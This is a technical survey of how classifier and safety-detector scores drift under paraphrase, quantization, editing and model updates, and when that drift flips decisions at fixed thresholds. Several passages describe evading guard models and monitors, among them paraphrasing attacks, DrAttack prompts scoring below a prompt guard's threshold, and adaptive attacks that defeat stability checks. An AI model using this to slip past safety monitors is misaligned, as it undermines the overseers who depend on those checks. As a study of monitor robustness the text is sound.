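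Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) report a related pattern in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, a bias audit of twelve models that choose among listed options. They asked each question about social stereotypes twice, swapping the positions of two answers between versions. They conclude that a model's confidence "tracks instability rather than bias". Low confidence would then suggest that the answer might depend on the order of the options, but wouldn't show that it was biased.

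After a swap, between 0.0% and 72.6% of answers changed, depending on the model. For Laya, the share was between 22% and 33%. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic changed far fewer decisions, 2.2%, on Khan and Tiwari's benchmark questions. A model's confidence can help rank inputs by how likely their decisions are to flip, but the number of flips also depends on the kind of change made.

A model's confidence can also completely fail to predict whether its decision will flip. In another part of the audit, a model saw two sentences and judged whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Swapping their order could change the probability it gave to the stereotypical sentence being the more stereotypical one between 1.00 and 0.005. A model that answers by position can be almost certain in both orders and still reverse its judgement.

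The useful measure for a detector is how far a score is from the detector's threshold, rather than confidence. If the threshold is 0.95, an operator who sent the inputs scoring nearest 0.5 for review would miss those whose decisions are most likely to flip.

### A guarantee based on the margin

Ranking inputs by margin doesn't establish how large a margin is enough. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh turn the margin into a guarantee for image classifiers. They made six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression.

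Their guarantee relies on the inequality mentioned earlier, that a flip requires γ, the gap between the two highest logits, to be at most √2 times the displacement. The displacement is the square root of the sum of the squared logit changes. For a decision to flip, another logit has to catch up with the one that was highest. If the highest logit changes by a and the other by b, the gap between them closes by at most |a| + |b|. That sum is at most √2 · √(a² + b²), which is at most √2 times the displacement.

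No smaller constant would work. If the top score falls by 1 and the second-highest rises by 1, a gap of 2 closes with a displacement of √2, so the gap is exactly √2 times the displacement.

To avoid running the changed versions of every new image, Kalita and Singh estimate from other images how large the displacement is likely to be:

1. Take n calibration images, run each one with and without the six changes, and record R, which is √2 times its largest displacement.
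2. Choose an acceptable risk β. Sort the values of R and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, this is the 951st smallest.
3. Run a new image once, unchanged, and certify it if its margin is greater than q.

The chance that an image is certified and then flips under any of the six changes is at most β. A certified image can flip only if its R is at least as large as its margin, which is greater than q. A new image's R has at most a β chance of exceeding q, provided that the calibration and test values are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Images drawn at random from one population meet this condition. If the new images come from a different population, q may be too small and the guarantee no longer holds.

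The method needs no correct labels, because R depends only on logits. It is a form of conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of calibration values to give guarantees without assuming a particular distribution.

The same argument works for a detector with a single logit. R becomes the largest absolute drift in that logit, and the detector certifies an input if its absolute margin exceeds q. Unlike the certificate from Kasa and colleagues, this version covers any threshold, so an operator can move the threshold without changing q.

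Kalita and Singh tested their certificate in 84 runs, covering 28 combinations of network and dataset with three random seeds each:

| Permitted risk (β) | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No run exceeded its permitted risk, which is a share of all images, not just certified ones. If 23.2% of images are certified, a 5% guarantee allows more than a fifth of the certified images to flip. In practice, fewer than one in a thousand certified images flipped.

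The certificate is very conservative. It treats every displacement as if it did as much damage as its size allows, although most displacements point in less harmful directions. At a permitted risk of 5%, it covered 63.5% of images for one family of networks on one dataset, but only 1.2% for another family on a different dataset. Because the certificate is so conservative, the lack of violations is weak evidence that the images were exchangeable. Directly checking the share of images with R above q is more informative. That share was significantly too high in 6 of the 84 runs at each level, compared with about four expected by chance.

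On one dataset of retinal scans, the calibration images had a different mix of diagnoses from the test images, so the guarantee didn't formally apply, although it wasn't violated there either. On photographs with artificial corruptions, a value of q calculated from clean images certified at most 0.8% of images. None of those flipped, but certifying so few images would have little practical use.

Kalita and Singh also used displacements to estimate flip rates directly. For an image with margin γ, they estimated the flip probability as the share of calibration images for which √2 times the displacement was at least γ. Across one group of runs, these estimates averaged 22.9%, while the actual flip rate was 5.4%. Displacement and margin together can therefore give a rough upper estimate of the number of flips, but here it was about four times the actual number.

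The size of the change to the image was an even poorer predictor of flips. On one dataset, brightening changed the pixels about twice as much as JPEG compression did (19.1 against 9.3 on the study's distance measure), but it flipped only 2.8% of labels, compared with 21.7% for compression.

### Whether drift reveals mistakes

A flip shows that a decision is unstable, but the original decision may still have been correct. Kalita and Singh tested whether images that the network had misclassified moved further than correctly classified ones. They sorted the images in each run into ten groups by margin to compare images with similar margins. Within these groups, displacement separated mistakes from correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. The AUROC was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs.

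This result is about mistakes, so displacement could still help predict flips. But in the convolutional networks, displacement was almost unrelated to margin, and most of the images whose decisions flipped had small margins. Those images could already be identified from the original output.

A score that combined the stability of an image's label and confidence was worse at finding mistakes than the network's original confidence. For the convolutional networks, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability alone had an AUROC of 0.508.

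Stability became more useful when the original confidence was misleading. With noisy images, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and the combined score's AUROC for finding mistakes was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Blurring was the most informative of the six changes, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blur removes some of the noise, so a label that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

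This advantage didn't carry over well to unfamiliar conditions. Adding stability to a model that already used confidence raised its AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when the researchers fitted the model to labelled examples of the same noise, but by 0.009 when they fitted it only to clean images.

Adversarial images, which are altered to cause a mistake, were the other exception. In one test, the attack could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. It made the network more confident in the wrong answer, so confidence did worse than chance at separating clean images from attacked ones, with an AUROC of 0.37. The combined stability score reached 0.83, and drift in the network's last internal layer reached 0.91. Score changes that don't show up as flips can therefore help reveal an attack.

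An attacker who knows about the stability check can get around it, but the attack then changes far fewer predictions. With a limit of 4 brightness levels, the ordinary attack changed 98% of predictions, and the stability score detected it with an AUROC of 0.81. When the attack also had to keep labels stable under the six changes, the AUROC fell as low as 0.09, but the attack changed only 6% of predictions. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and do not claim that the check would withstand stronger ones.

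## If scores move and labels hold, is the detector fragile?

Suppose paraphrasing 1,000 attacks lowers a guard model's scores by an average of 2 logits, but the guard still flags every attack. Some would call this harmless because only the guard's decisions affect anyone. Others would say the guard has lost margin, which will matter as soon as someone changes the threshold, uses the score directly or paraphrases more heavily.

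### The case for counting only decisions

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that we should judge a classifier by the consequences of its decisions. They give a false alarm a cost of c and a missed target a cost of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1, and define

regret = c × (share of inputs falsely flagged) + (1 − c) × (share of inputs that are missed targets).

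If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is c. A threshold of 0.95 therefore suits an operator who considers a false alarm 19 times as bad as a miss. Once the threshold is fixed, a score affects regret only by which side of the threshold it falls on. If an attack's score drops from 0.95 to 0.70, regret at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same.

Comparing models by drift can also misidentify which one is less stable. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to divide probability between two patients competing for the same treatment. Like detectors, these models produced a continuous number that a threshold, here 0.5, turned into a decision. Person A had an 85% chance of successful treatment, and Person B had either 82.5% or 78.75%. After each model answered, the researchers added a contrast between the patients and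 asked again. In one contrast, Person A had no dependents and Person B was a primary caregiver.

The largest average shift in the main experiment was DeepSeek V4 Flash's move towards Person B in the caregiver contrast. Yet DeepSeek switched its recommendation to Person B in only 19% of runs, because it had started further below 0.5 under some conditions. GPT-5-mini moved less on average but switched in 81% of runs. Ranked by mean drift, DeepSeek would be the least stable model, even though GPT-5-mini changed its recommendation over four times as often.

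Gibson and colleagues still made the mean shift their primary measure, mainly for statistical reasons. They ran each condition 20 times and, based on a pilot with GPT-5-mini, expected a 95% margin of error of 0.010 to 0.014 for the mean shift on the most sensitive contrasts. By comparison, if 10 of 20 runs flip, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is about 30% to 70%. The mean shift also reflects score changes that don't cross the threshold.

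These are good reasons to measure drift, but they don't show that drift matters more than flips. A hospital that acted only on the recommendations would care more about GPT-5-mini's 81%, even if it knew the mean shifts precisely. Pooling also solves much of the statistical problem, since the 19% and 81% each cover about 80 runs and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

However, the flip rate counted only switches to Person B, so it missed an effect of age. When the added contrast was that Person A was younger and Person B older, the models' probabilities tended to move towards Person A, who was already ahead. Irrelevant additions, such as whether a patient's case number was odd or even, caused no significant drift, so the age effect is unlikely to come simply from asking twice.

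The result also doesn't apply to every current model. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no drift in smaller tests under the conditions most likely to cause it.

### When the score has other uses

The argument from consequences supports the opposite view when the threshold isn't settled. Flores and colleagues recommend averaging regret over the thresholds an operator might plausibly use. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, this average is proportional to the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for a target and 0 otherwise).

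For the attack whose score fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.09, although the label at 0.5 hasn't changed. This increase may exaggerate the problem, since few operators would consider every threshold from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues therefore derive a version of the squared error that covers only a plausible range of thresholds. If the threshold will be between 0.4 and 0.6, the drift adds no error, because the detector flags the attack before and after the drift at every threshold in that range. If it will be between 0.6 and 0.9, the detector now misses the attack at two-thirds of the possible thresholds.

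Some systems also use the score to rank posts, not just to label them. A moderation team that can review 50 posts a day might take the 50 with the highest scores. A harmful post whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 could drop out of the queue, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag it. If every post's score fell but the order stayed the same, the team would still review the same 50.

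When a system combines detectors, score drift in one can flip the system's decision. Suppose a service averages two detectors' scores and blocks any message that averages at least 0.5. One detector scores a message 0.95 and the other 0.30, so the average is 0.625 and the service blocks it. If a paraphrase lowers the 0.95 to 0.60 and doesn't change the other score, the average falls to 0.45 and the message gets through, even though neither detector's own label has changed at a threshold of 0.5.

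A stronger version of the same change could still push the score across the threshold. Gibson and colleagues compared neutral contrasts with more loaded wording, such as "marginalized minority background" in place of "minority background". For GPT-5-mini, the loaded wording raised the flip rate from 61% to 92% for race and from 68% to 94% for wealth. The other three models had smaller increases because they had started further from the threshold. The size of the first shift therefore wasn't enough to predict the effect of the stronger wording.

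### Stable labels that were wrong from the start

A detector can also keep its labels because it was already misclassifying almost everything. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 AI-text detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, before and after a native-speaking editor revised them. Most of the documents predate ChatGPT, so the researchers could treat an AI label on those as a false positive.

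The table shows three detectors' results on the 57,207 most heavily edited documents, in which the characters added and deleted totaled more than 20% of the original length. Entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about each next token, BiScope combines several measures of how predictable the text is, and MAGE is a trained classifier.

| Detector | Shift in standard deviations | Mean change on a 0–1 scale | False positives before editing | False positives after editing |
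|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | +0.71 | +0.025 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| BiScope | −0.83 | −0.031 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| MAGE | −0.40 | −0.160 | 25.3% | 9.4% |

MAGE had the smallest shift in standard deviations but by far the largest change in false positives. Entropy's shift of 0.71 standard deviations is 0.025 on the score's own scale, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.035. That is probably the spread of the score changes. The spread of the scores themselves seems to be about twice as large, judging by the paper's comparison of documents from before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to that spread, editing moved Entropy's scores by about 0.35 standard deviations.

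Entropy's labels hardly changed because nearly every text was already on the wrong side of the threshold. Only 0.4% of the texts were unflagged before editing and 0.2% afterwards, so at most 0.6% can have flipped. BiScope's labels were also fairly stable, with at most 3.5% flipping, but nearly all its labels were correct. That doesn't show BiScope is a good detector, since the study included no AI-written texts.

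Park and colleagues converted each detector's output to a 0–1 scale and applied the same untuned threshold of 0.5 to all 13. At that threshold, Entropy flags 99.6% of human texts as AI-written. To make it usable, an operator would have to raise the threshold considerably, which would put it much closer to the scores of ordinary human texts.

Suppose the operator raised the threshold until Entropy flagged 5% of the unedited texts. If the scores were normally distributed and heavy editing raised them all by 0.35 standard deviations, the false-positive rate would rise to about 10%. The real distribution may have a different shape, but a drift that barely changes the labels at a threshold of 0.5 could plausibly double the number of false accusations at another threshold someone might use.

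The change in the false-positive rate depends on the threshold. Park and colleagues claim it doesn't, because both versions of a document are held to the same threshold, but that reasoning holds only for the change in score. With a threshold of 0, all 13 detectors would flag both versions of every text, so the change in the false-positive rate would be zero for each of them.

### Does drift give early warning?

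Score drift that is harmless now might still predict later errors. That would be useful because operators rarely know the correct labels for live traffic. Kasa and colleagues advise operators to monitor probabilities, but many drift monitors instead measure changes in the inputs or in the detector's internal features, so we can't assume that their results apply to score drift.

The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic gets too large. In 86.8% of the tests, it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream with no shift.

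The reference prompts were benign and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by giving the harmful prompts higher scores. The paper therefore claims to detect a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on varied traffic unless the operator recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, use the detector's internal features and ignore its score. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) had already compared the features of incoming recordings with those of a reference set, but as whole distributions. The newer monitor judges each recording separately:

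1. It measures how far the recording's features lie from those of the genuine recordings in the training data, and how far from those of the fakes.
2. It counts the recording as close to a group if its distance is within the range that covers 95% of that group's training recordings.
3. If the recording is close to exactly one group, the detector's decision stands. If it is close to both or neither, the monitor sends it to review.

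The researchers tested two detector designs, AASIST and MHFA, each trained on one of two collections of real and fake speech. Each cell below gives the detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common), followed by the share of recordings the monitor sent to review:

| Detector and training data | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild |
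|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 0.13% / 17.9% | 10.86% / 23.2% | 6.96% / 75.5% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 1.37% / 21.0% | 17.47% / 20.3% | 7.31% / 58.3% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 7.84% / 99.7% | 3.60% / 78.0% | 8.60% / 90.7% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 18.20% / 95.1% | 4.36% / 81.1% | 18.18% / 79.5% |

The review rate is a poor guide to the error rate. When the MHFA detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 was tested on ASVspoof 5 instead, its equal error rate rose from 1.37% to 17.47%, but its review rate fell slightly. For the two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, about four-fifths of recordings went to review even in tests on that same collection. Prokeš and colleagues attribute this partly to genuine recordings, which had also drifted from the training data, presumably because of different audio compression and recording conditions.

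The monitor prevented many fakes from passing as genuine without review. With a threshold of 0.5, the AASIST detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 32.28% of the fakes in that collection, and the monitor reduced this to 0.02%. Reviewing the same share of recordings at random would still have let about 7% of the fakes through. On ASVspoof 2019, the monitor reduced acceptance from 59.43% to 0.15%, but it sent 99.7% of recordings to review. Random review at that rate would have reduced acceptance to about 0.18%, so nearly all of that improvement came from reviewing almost everything. These comparisons are approximate because the monitor may send fakes and genuine recordings to review at different rates.

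Such a monitor can be useful where missing a fake would do serious harm and reviewers have time. The experiment doesn't show that scores drift before errors appear, because it used fixed collections of recordings rather than a stream in which a detector gradually got worse.

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) found almost the opposite of an early warning in streams of prompts. Each language model output had a risk score, such as the probability that it was toxic, and the paper tested methods that keep adjusting a threshold so that only 10% of scores exceed it. It measured drift from the prompts alone, as the average distance between a new prompt and earlier ones, with similar prompts counting for more.

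When the type of prompt changed, larger jumps in drift tended to be followed by fewer violations, with correlations from −0.66 to −0.25 across three sets of streams built from real model outputs. In one set, based on prompts that can provoke toxic text, violations occurred in 12.1% of the first 25 steps after a change and in 9.0% of the next 125. Drift barely moved at these changes, from 1.354 to 1.362, so monitoring drift would have missed this temporary rise.

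Drift technically met the criterion for success that Opoku and Banahene had set in advance. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the violation rate was 2.4 percentage points higher among the tenth of prompts with the most drift than among the rest, but in the two sets of toxicity streams it was 4.4 and 2.7 points lower. They therefore treat drift as a measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is, not as an alarm.

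The result is hard to apply to a detector with a frozen threshold, because it came from a setup where each violation changes the threshold for later outputs. The drift also came from the prompts, so the result doesn't show that drift in a detector's scores would be equally unhelpful.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables of data, gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that the change in accuracy depends only on how much of the data moves into the region where the model makes mistakes. No statistic calculated without labels can detect this movement directly. The paper's shift test raised false alarms on four harmless shifts.

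Adding a second test, based on the model's confidence, removed most of the false alarms on three of those four datasets. On the fourth, a bank marketing dataset, the model's confidence fell sharply even though the shift was harmless, so both tests gave false alarms and the large change in output would have misled an operator. The second test can also suppress a true alarm when the model is overconfident.

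*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining a shift as harmful when the model's expected loss rises too much. Under that definition, drift is at most a reason to check for harm, for instance by labelling a sample of recent inputs.

None of these studies tested whether drift in a detector's scores comes before its errors. The closest evidence is Kalita and Singh's result that displacement was almost useless for finding misclassified images once they had accounted for margin. Score drift is therefore a plausible but unproven early warning of errors.

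### How to tell whether the drift matters

The first things to check are the detector's false-positive rate and recall on unchanged inputs, at the threshold the operator will use. Entropy's 99.6% false-positive rate would have shown that its stable labels weren't a sign of robustness.

The next check is how much margin remains after the change. Suppose two guards each lose 2 logits on every attack and neither loses a flag. The first guard's margins fall from 8 to 6, which leaves plenty of room. The second guard's fall from 2.5 to 0.5, so a further change a quarter as large would make it miss every attack. Both guards have the same mean drift and flip rate, so the difference is visible only in the margins. With real inputs, the lower quantiles of the remaining margins are more useful than the average, because the inputs closest to the threshold will flip first. If repeated runs with nothing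 changed move scores by 0.5 or more, the second guard's labels may already be unreliable.

A dose-response curve shows whether a stronger change would push scores across the threshold. The researcher applies the same kind of change to the same inputs at several strengths, then plots drift and flip rate at each one. If a guard with a margin of 6 logits drifts by 2, 4 and 6 as the paraphrasing gets heavier, slightly heavier paraphrasing would remove its flags. If it drifts by 2, 2.8 and 3.1, the effect may be levelling off well short of the threshold.

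Park and colleagues' data come close to such a curve. They sorted documents into five groups by how much the editor had changed, and MAGE's mean shift grew steadily from −0.032 in the least edited group to −0.214 in the most edited. But the groups contained different documents, and those needing heavy editing may have differed in other ways. For every detector, the amount of editing explained at most 4.1% of the variation in score changes.

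Scores didn't always move in a constant direction, either. Entropy's scores fell by 0.009 in the least edited group but rose in the other four, while BiScope's rose by 0.009 in the least edited group and then fell. These two detectors don't fit Park and colleagues' conclusion that more editing amplifies a detector's response without changing its direction. A researcher who tested them only on light edits would have predicted the wrong direction for heavier edits.

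The operator should also list everyone who uses the score and what they do with it, since the same drift can matter for one use and not for another:

| Use of the score | Drift has an effect if it |
|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | crosses that threshold |
| Two thresholds with human review between them | crosses either threshold |
| A review queue of fixed length | changes which inputs are near the top |
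| An average with another detector | moves the average across the system's threshold |
| A threshold that may change | crosses any threshold the operator might adopt |

The operator has little reason to worry about the drift if they use the scores only with one fixed threshold, the detector is accurate at that threshold, and plenty of margin remains at the strongest plausible dose. If the scores also determine the order of a review queue, the operator needs to compare the top of the queue before and after the change, even if no label has flipped.

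## How can the average score change little while decisions flip?

In a hypothetical example, a guard with a threshold of 0.5 scores 100 attacks at 0.70 each and 100 harmless prompts at 0.30 each. After an update, each attack scores 0.45 and each harmless prompt scores 0.55. The average score stays at 0.50, but every label flips, and the guard now misclassifies all 200 prompts.

### Opposite changes cancel

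The cancellation depends on the mix of inputs. If only 1% of the prompts were attacks, the same changes would raise the average score from 0.304 to 0.549. Changes that barely move the average on a balanced benchmark can therefore move it obviously in live traffic with few attacks.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while decisions flip. In *The Vulnerability Window*, storing one reward model's weights in 4 bits changed 2.68% of its preferences but lowered its accuracy by only 0.34 points. Because the model chooses between two replies, every flip changes whether the decision is right, so about 1.5% of decisions went from right to wrong and 1.2% from wrong to right. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that 8-bit conversions of image models changed 2.4% to 4.1% of decisions even when accuracy held. Two conversions calibrated on different images disagreed about as often, so much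 of the change may be ordinary variation between builds.

Gains and losses balance well even though a good model has many more right decisions to lose than wrong ones to fix. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains this for multiple-choice questions: wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so a larger share of them change. Suppose a detector is right about 900 of 1,000 inputs. If 2% of its right decisions and 18% of its wrong ones flip, it loses 18 and gains 18. Accuracy stays at 90%, although 3.6% of decisions have changed. Cancellation is easier for a two-class detector than for a multiple-choice model, because a wrong label that flips always becomes right.

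### Small changes near the threshold

Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs score 0.51 and the rest are far from the threshold of 0.5. If those 50 scores fall by 0.02 and the others don't move, the average falls by 0.001 but 5% of decisions flip.

Flips can be concentrated near the threshold even when the changes affect all inputs alike. *The Vulnerability Window* models quantization as random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, added to every margin. The noise hardly changes the average score because its mean is zero, but it flips an input with margin m with probability Φ(−|m|/σ). That probability is 31% for a margin of 0.5σ and 2.3% for a margin of 2σ. Across 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, 88.9% to 100% of flips had margins below 2σ.

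The earlier result for Clef-flash also held, slightly less strongly, for a 27-billion-parameter model in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. The 17.7% of questions on which that model was least confident accounted for 79% to 99% of its flips, depending on the compressed version.

When score changes are large enough, flips are no longer concentrated near the threshold. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, margin was useful for identifying at-risk inputs only when a conversion preserved accuracy. The worst conversions flipped most inputs, including many that can't have been near the threshold.

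### A few large changes lost in the mean

Suppose a stream of 10,000 messages contains 20 attacks, all of which a detector scores at 0.95. If paraphrasing lowers those 20 scores to 0.05, recall falls from 100% to zero, but the average score over the whole stream falls by only 0.0018. If the harmless messages' scores also rose by about 0.0018 each, the average wouldn't change.

### Why low thresholds make this worse

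A score can cross a threshold near zero with only a tiny change in probability. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt guard that turns each prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and passes it to a small classifier. On 2,000 harmless prompts, the average score was 0.0021 and the highest was 0.027. The guard's default threshold is 0.25, well above all of these scores.

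The researchers also tested 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame. These prompts scored about 0.05 on average. The guard caught none of them at a threshold of 0.25 or 0.07, 75% at 0.04, and all of them at 0.03. At 0.03, it reportedly flagged no harmless prompts.

From these results, we can work out what would happen if an operator set the threshold at 0.03 and every DrAttack score then fell by the same amount:

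| Fall in every attack score | Attacks still flagged at 0.03 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 58% |
| 0.03 | 33% |
| 0.04 | 0% |

If this attack family's scores fell by 0.04, the detector would no longer catch any of its attacks. The average over all 2,060 prompts would fall by only about 0.001, and a dashboard that rounds to two decimal places would show 0.00 both before and after.

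A fall in score from 0.05 to 0.02 is a drift of only 0.03 on the probability scale but 0.95 on the logit scale, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Small score changes around a threshold close to 1 also correspond to large logit changes.

Some of the figures in *Reflex-Guard* conflict. The text puts most DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, but a threshold of 0.03 would then miss those prompts, and their mean could hardly be 0.05. The detection rates imply scores between 0.03 and 0.07, which fits the mean much better. The absence of false alarms at 0.03 is also doubtful. The paper reports a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, which implies about 120 false alarms on a test set of the stated size. Those false alarms couldn't have occurred on the same prompts if no harmless one scored above 0.027. The example shows how narrow the range of useful thresholds can be on such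 a scale, but 0.03 may not separate attacks from harmless prompts as cleanly as reported.

### The same confidence in a different answer

Some monitors track confidence, the probability of the more likely class. Suppose a guard scores 50 prompts at 0.90 and another 50 at 0.10, and an update swaps the two groups' scores. Confidence is 0.90 for every prompt before and after the update, and the average score stays at 0.50, but all 100 labels flip.

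At low thresholds, a guard's confidence in its more likely class can even rise when its decision flips. With a threshold of 0.03, a guard flags a prompt that scores 0.05, although the prompt's probability of being "safe" is 0.95. If the score falls to 0.02, the guard stops flagging the prompt, and its confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.98.

Confidence can also stay high when a model's accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on subtypes missing from their training data, such as a new kind of animal within a known category. On three datasets, accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower than on familiar subtypes, and on a fourth it was 7 to 13 points lower. Confidence was only 2 to 16 points lower. The familiar and unfamiliar subtypes were tested with different images, so the gap shows a change in population rather than decisions flipping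 on the same images.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) compares French inputs with edited versions. Among Qwen3-14B's predictions with confidence between 40% and 50%, average confidence was about 46% for both the original and the heavily edited inputs, but accuracy was 50.9% on the originals and 33.6% on the edited versions. The two groups may contain different inputs, because editing can move a prediction into or out of that confidence range.

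The share of predictions above a confidence cut-off can estimate accuracy better than average confidence does. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, estimates of accuracy on corrupted images were off by an average of 9.1 points using average confidence and 4.9 points using the share of predictions above a fitted cut-off.

### Random noise in the embeddings

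Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a more extreme failure. They used two Qwen language models to embed 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a simple classifier to recognise toxicity from the embeddings. They then froze the classifier and added random noise to the test comments' embeddings to imitate a model update. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance, but mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. They report that 72% of the misclassifications were high-confidence, with a probability above 0.8 for the predicted class.

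The paper gives no flip rate, but we can estimate a minimum. Before the noise, the classifier's calibration error was 1.2%, so its accuracy was within 1.2 points of its mean confidence of 85%, or at least 83.8%. After the noise, its accuracy was 51.7%. If these figures describe the same run, at least 32% of decisions flipped. According to the paper, noise can reverse a logit's sign without making it smaller, so the classifier becomes confident in the other answer.

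The failure was easier to notice than the 14% drop in average confidence suggests. With two classes, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.73 was about a third of the largest drop possible. On 2,000 test comments, sampling error in the average would be below 0.01. An operator comparing the two averages would therefore notice the drop, but couldn't tell from it that the classifier had stopped working.

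The 72% mostly reflects how often the classifier is confident at all, because once scores are no better than chance, wrong answers are about as likely to be confident as right ones. The paper gives no comparable figure from before the noise. It also reports that 38.4% of all test comments were confident errors. At an accuracy of 51.7%, that would be about 80% of the errors rather than 72%, so the two figures may come from different runs.

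Noise of σ = 0.02 turns the smaller model's embeddings by about 31°, not the roughly 1° that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates separately, so the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60, compared with 1 for the embedding. The paper also reports that noise below σ = 0.01 lowered AUROC by less than 5%. Since σ = 0.01 is a turn of about 17°, the classifier was fairly tolerant of noise up to that level.

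In another of their tests, they added the same small vector to every embedding, then rescaled each one to its original length. The paper reports that AUROC fell to around chance in this test too. This is hard to explain, because adding a constant vector moves every logit in a linear classifier by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, and rescaling should make little difference.

Real updates usually do much less damage to the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes trained on two language models, then ran them on updated versions of those models. For each type of quantization, the median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.006. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, with medians from −0.037 to −0.057, and 13.75% of the probe tests after fine-tuning gave an AUROC below 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring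 Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one small model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of standard probes by roughly 8 to 10 points. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found no AUROC change above 0.0058 in 18 comparisons using publicly released models, although decisions at a fixed threshold could still change substantially.

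The difference is probably because random noise moves each text's embedding independently, whereas an update applies the same new weights to every text, so similar texts tend to move together. Duan found that probes retrained on the updated models typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance, so the embeddings still contained the information, but the old probes no longer extracted it correctly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates and that the size of real drift is unknown. Their experiment shows that confidence can stay fairly high while a classifier fails, but not that a routine update would cause such a failure.

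### Statistics that expose the flips

For each of the invented cases, a different statistic reveals what the average conceals:

| Case | Change in the average | Statistic that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks fall from 0.70 to 0.45, harmless prompts rise from 0.30 to 0.55 | Mean score: 0 | Mean absolute drift: 0.25 |
| 50 of 1,000 inputs fall from 0.51 to 0.49 | Mean score: −0.001 | Mean drift of inputs within 0.02 of the threshold: −0.02 |
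| 20 of 10,000 inputs fall from 0.95 to 0.05 | Mean score: −0.0018 | 99.9th percentile of absolute drift: 0.90 |
| Two equal groups swap scores of 0.90 and 0.10 | Mean confidence: 0 | Mean change in the probability of the original class: −0.80 |

Mean absolute drift would not have helped much in the second and third cases, where it is only 0.001 and 0.0018. The choice of quantile matters too, because the 99th percentile would be zero in the third case, where only 0.2% of the inputs moved. An operator with labelled data could avoid this problem by calculating drift for attacks alone, which would give a mean of −0.90.

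For the last statistic, the original class should be the label the detector gave, which may not be the more probable class when the threshold is low. For example, if a guard with a threshold of 0.03 flags a prompt that scores 0.05, the statistic should track the probability of "unsafe".

Margin bands are also more informative in logits at such a threshold. A quarter of the DrAttack prompts scored between 0.03 and 0.04, so they started within 0.3 logits of the lower threshold.

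## Why can AUROC stay high while decisions at a fixed threshold fail?

AUROC compares scores only with each other. If every score falls by 2, each attack still outscores the same harmless inputs as before, so AUROC doesn't change. A frozen threshold, which an operator sets on reference data and then leaves alone, doesn't fall with the scores, so many decisions can change.

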